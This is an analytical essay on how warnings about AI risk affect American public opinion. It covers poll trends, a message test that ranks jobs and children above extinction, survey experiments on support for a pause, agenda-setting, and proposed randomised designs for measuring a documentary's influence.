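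Both results can be true of the same person. Like Dana, the bookkeeper, people can become more worried about AI without making it a higher priority, and they can tell a pollster that human control of AI is very important without giving anything up.

Even people who fear the worst often don't treat AI as a priority. Two polls taken a month apart found that a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, but only 16% named AI as a priority. Comparing different polls gives only a rough estimate, but even if everyone in the 16% belonged to that third, more than half of the people who saw a high risk would have left AI off their list. Some of them may think politicians can't do anything about it, and others may have ticked "high risk" without meaning much by it. Either way, a speaker who persuades people that AI could end humanity has not necessarily persuaded them to ask for a law.

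Support for particular policies also depends on how the question is worded. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. That wording gives people a reason to say yes. "Human control" is also vague, since it could mean preventing a takeover or having a doctor check a computer's diagnosis. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction as still unlikely.

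AI may also be turning into a party issue. In the June 2025 Pew survey, Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about AI. In the October 2026 poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The two surveys asked different questions, so some of the gap may not be new. But between the surveys, President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Kahan's experiments suggest that supporters often follow such cues. About half of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, which makes it hard for a worried voter to know whom to support.

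### Jobs, children or extinction?

Philip Trippenbach and colleagues think that talking about extinction will not make AI a priority for voters. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. All four accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, so their disagreement with people like Eliezer Yudkowsky is about what to tell the public.

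In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about specific effects of AI, 60% were concerned about relationships and 57% about jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI less as a problem in itself than as one of several things making life harder and less secure.

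Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. First, people avoid thinking about death, though the evidence for this is mixed. Second, people underestimate repeated doubling. Something that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, but someone who assumes each doubling adds only as much as the first will expect sevenfold growth. A scenario like *AI 2027*, which depends on accelerating progress, may therefore seem absurd. Third, people pay more attention to information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that no experiment has shown that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

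They also looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were rare even at their peak in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk. An international summit on AI safety that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about a sixteen-year-old's suicide that had led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. This suggests that people are more interested in a death they can picture than in a forecast. But searches measure curiosity about the news, and someone who fears extinction may use other search terms or feel no need to look it up.

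### What the message test measured

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 rounds, respondents picked the strongest and the weakest of four randomly chosen messages.

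Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose. It can't show how far apart the messages are in their effect on behaviour. Suppose that out of 100 people who read one message, the number who would write to a politician is as follows:

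| Theme | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 10 | 40 |
| Children | 9 | 30 |
| Weapons | 8 | 20 |
| Extinction | 7 | 1 |

If everyone prefers the messages in this order, the extinction message will rank last in both cases. A campaigner should probably drop it in case B, but in case A the difference is three letters per hundred people. The method would give the same ranking even if none of the messages led anyone to write a letter.

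Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. For example, one badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the mental health theme's overall result. People picked that theme's other two messages as strongest about as often as weakest.

Two of the researchers' other findings weaken their case. Around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as were concerned about jobs or relationships, so the public doesn't dismiss the danger outright. People in the focus groups cared about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which did best in the test, might therefore lead more people to retrain than to take political action.

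Trippenbach and colleagues hope that demands for protection from everyday harms will lead to laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A government that wants to protect teenagers from chatbots might require companies to test every model before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for damage. Those rules could later apply to more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single issue, "the environment". They admit that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots.

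### The case for naming the catastrophe

That possibility is a good reason to state the larger danger openly. A retraining grant would help Dana if she lost her job but would do nothing to stop an AI from escaping control. Voters who have heard only about jobs would have no reason to object if politicians offered only the grant.

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, wants a mass movement against catastrophic risk. He argues that competition will keep companies from slowing down on their own, that safety researchers need more time, and that only public pressure can make governments provide it. He cites a 2023 survey in which 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI. He thinks people haven't grasped what the risk implies, and that explaining it can change that. Most of the sceptics he had talked to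 seemed not to know what the risks were.

Wilson also credits campaigns against nuclear weapons with helping to bring about treaties in 1963 and 1987. But that precedent is mixed, since the United States never adopted the nuclear freeze that most of its public supported.

About 80% of the 100 people who read one of Wilson's short texts said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control of AI averaged 2.04 on a scale from −1 (less supportive) to 3 (much more supportive), while the other three texts averaged 1.56 to 1.60. Only 25 people read each text, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. None of the texts was about jobs or children, so the result doesn't show that catastrophe is a more persuasive subject.

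### Support for a pause

The Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 surveys provide better evidence that warnings about extinction can change what people want. Before and after reading or watching a news item, participants said whether companies should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and whether the government should impose a ban if companies didn't stop. The table gives the averages from the Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*.

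| Proposal | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | "Yes" or "maybe" before | "Yes" or "maybe" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should pause | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| Government should impose a ban | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

Support for a government ban rose by 13 points but remained well short of a majority, while opposition fell from 44% to 31%. Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a pause. Ratings rose most, by 1.5 points, after Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and the CNN interview with Stuart Russell, and by only 0.1 to 0.3 points after the two Fox News items.

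Yudkowsky's result counts against the idea that blunt talk of extinction puts people off, since his article was headed "Shut It Down". But he was also arguing for a policy, as were Russell and Gary Marcus, whose interviews produced the highest support for a company pause, at 54% each. Participants heard a professor call for a pause and minutes later answered a survey question about whether they wanted one, so some of the rise could be a demand effect. There was also no comparison group. Still, the results suggest that a warning should name the policy it is meant to support. In the experiment with mock news articles, a list of AI's risks had only a small effect on support for regulation.

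The Observatory's surveys and the message test are compatible, because a warning about extinction could raise support for a pause even if a warning about jobs raised it more. Researchers could compare the two by randomly assigning people to one of the warnings or to an unrelated text, then inviting everyone to email a politician and counting who does. They could also ask what each person wants the law to say. If the jobs warning produced twice as many emails but most of them asked for retraining, the two sides would still disagree about which warning had worked better.

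### From answers to actions

Saying that one would vote in an imaginary referendum takes less effort than taking action. The Existential Risk Observatory recommended checking survey answers against people's behaviour. One measure of behaviour is the number of emails that Siliconversations' viewers sent to politicians, which was about 2,000. Even if all of them came from the United States, that would be fewer than five for each member of the House of Representatives.

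A comparison group would show how many emails a video caused. Suppose a campaign group sends 10,000 supporters a video with a link for writing to a politician, and 250 of them write. It sends only the link to another 10,000, chosen at random, and 200 write. The video then caused 50 of the first group's 250 emails. Groups could test appeals for donations or new members in the same way.

Career changes are harder to study because they are rare and slow. The three people who credited Robert Miles's videos with their careers in AI safety could be right, but they may have watched because they were already interested in the subject. Even so, three careers could matter more than thousands of emails, and an ordinary survey of viewers would not detect them.

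### How a talk can affect people who never hear it

A talk that changes few minds directly can still influence the public through the news. In 1968, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The voters' ranking closely matched the amount of news coverage each issue received. McCombs and Shaw used the term agenda-setting for the media's power to make an issue seem important by covering it, whatever people think should be done about it. The match alone could mean that journalists were following the public, but in later experiments by Shanto Iyengar and his colleagues, people who watched news programmes edited to include stories about weak national defences came to rank defence as more important.

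Agenda-setting affects salience, where AI lags, and it usually depends on repetition. A film that puts AI on the front page for three days will probably raise AI's ranking among public concerns less than a year of stories about electricity bills raises that of the cost of living.

The social amplification of risk is a broader account of how worry spreads. The geographer Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and six colleagues proposed it in 1988 to explain why some accidents that kill few people transform an industry while deadlier hazards attract little notice. It works roughly like this:

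1. An accident happens, or someone reports a danger.
2. Journalists, scientists, campaigners and officials pass on the news. Each decides what to emphasise and what it means.
3. People react, perhaps by avoiding a product or demanding a law.
4. Their reactions have further effects, such as new rules or lost sales, which can spread to other companies and industries.

Worry can grow or shrink at each step. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter and more expensive rules for the whole American nuclear industry. A film like *The AI Doc* could similarly affect how people interpret the next AI incident. Viewers, including journalists, may treat a misbehaving model as a sign of future danger instead of a software fault. A survey on the night of the screening would miss this effect because the incident wouldn't have happened yet.

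This account is more useful for describing what happened than for predicting it, since it allows worry to grow or shrink at every step. The word "amplification" also implies that the risk has a known size that people then exaggerate. Experts disagree about the size of the risk of AI takeover, so a film that makes people more worried could be exaggerating the danger or correcting earlier neglect of it.

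Other people can also pass on a message. Studies of elections in the 1940s found that voters were influenced mainly by opinion leaders, people they knew who followed the news more closely than they did. When Dana's brother sends her the link to *The AI Doc*, his recommendation may influence her as much as anything in the film.

Officials may be the most important audience. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. They take this as a reason to make AI a higher priority for the public. The same research is also a reason to speak to elites, as Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin did when they presented "The AI Dilemma" to heads of institutions before putting it on YouTube. If one senator in the audience drafted a bill, that could matter more than a million views, although nobody could prove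 that the talk was the reason.

### Crediting a trend to a talk

People who warn about AI sometimes cite polls as evidence that the public increasingly agrees with them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives one of the most relevant trends. The Observatory has asked five groups of about 300 Americans each what they think is most likely to cause human extinction. The table shows the results alongside some events that happened between surveys.

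| Period | Share who named AI | Warnings | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 7% to 12% | "The AI Dilemma" | The spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 12% to 15% | Statement on extinction, Munk debate | International summit on AI safety |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15% to 24% | The AI 2027 video | Chatbot suicide cases, the MechaHitler episode |
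| December 2025 to the 2026 survey | 24% to 34% | *The AI Doc* | More capable models, incidents with AI systems |

The last rise is too large to be chance, and it weakens Trippenbach and colleagues' 2025 claim that years of warnings had not led to growing concern about extinction. But awareness is not the same as concern, and the warnings may not have caused the rise. The Observatory guesses that the causes were faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" of widely reported incidents. It also considers its method rough, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

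Audience size limits how much a film or video could have contributed directly. The United States has about 270 million adults, so ten percentage points represent 27 million people. *The AI Doc* sold roughly 106,000 cinema tickets. If each ticket had gone to a different adult who had never thought of AI as a cause of extinction, and all of them had changed their answer, the share would have risen by 0.04 points. For the AI 2027 video, which had 8.9 million views by the end of 2025, the same generous assumptions give 3.3 points of the nine-point rise between April 2024 and December 2025. The true figure must be much lower, because many views came from other countries or from people who soon stopped watching, although the Observatory recruits participants online, so they may be more likely than other adults to have seen the video. Any larger effect would have to come from streaming or the indirect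 routes.

A Quinnipiac poll released on 30 March 2026 found that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). *The AI Doc* opened that month, so almost all of the rise must have happened before the film and can't be attributed to it.

Fear of losing jobs was also growing. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to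 30% between late 2024 and August 2026.

Opposition to data centres grew even faster. In December 2025, 32% of Americans opposed building one in their community. Boudreau reported that 58% did by September 2026, mostly because of energy costs and water use. Over the same nine months, the share who named AI as a political priority rose from 7% to 16%. The question doesn't separate those who may fear a takeover from those who may be thinking of their electricity bill.

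### Designs that could separate the causes

A distributor could help researchers measure a film's effect by releasing it in different places at different times. Researchers would choose forty similar towns, randomly select twenty to get the film in the first week, and give it to the rest five weeks later. If the share of people who name AI as a priority rose from 16% to 21% in the early towns before the second release, and from 16% to 19% in the others, the film would account for two of the five points, because national news about jobs or rogue models reaches both groups. Gerber and colleagues used a similar design to study television advertisements in a race for governor.

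If the film is already available everywhere, researchers can randomly offer some people a free ticket. Not everyone will use it, and some people in the comparison group will watch anyway, so they have to adjust the result:

*effect on people who watched because of the offer = difference in average answers ÷ difference in share who watched*

Suppose 30% of people given a free ticket watch the film, compared with 5% of the others, and average concern a month later is 6.0 in the first group and 5.8 in the second. The effect of watching is 0.2 ÷ 0.25, or 0.8 points. This calculation works only if the offer itself doesn't change anyone's concern. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.2.

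Both designs would miss any effect of a film's publicity on people who don't watch it, and that effect may have been large for *The Day After*. Daily polls around the release could show whether salience jumps when the publicity begins. But pollsters would need a few weeks without a major AI incident or new model, and such periods were rare in 2026.
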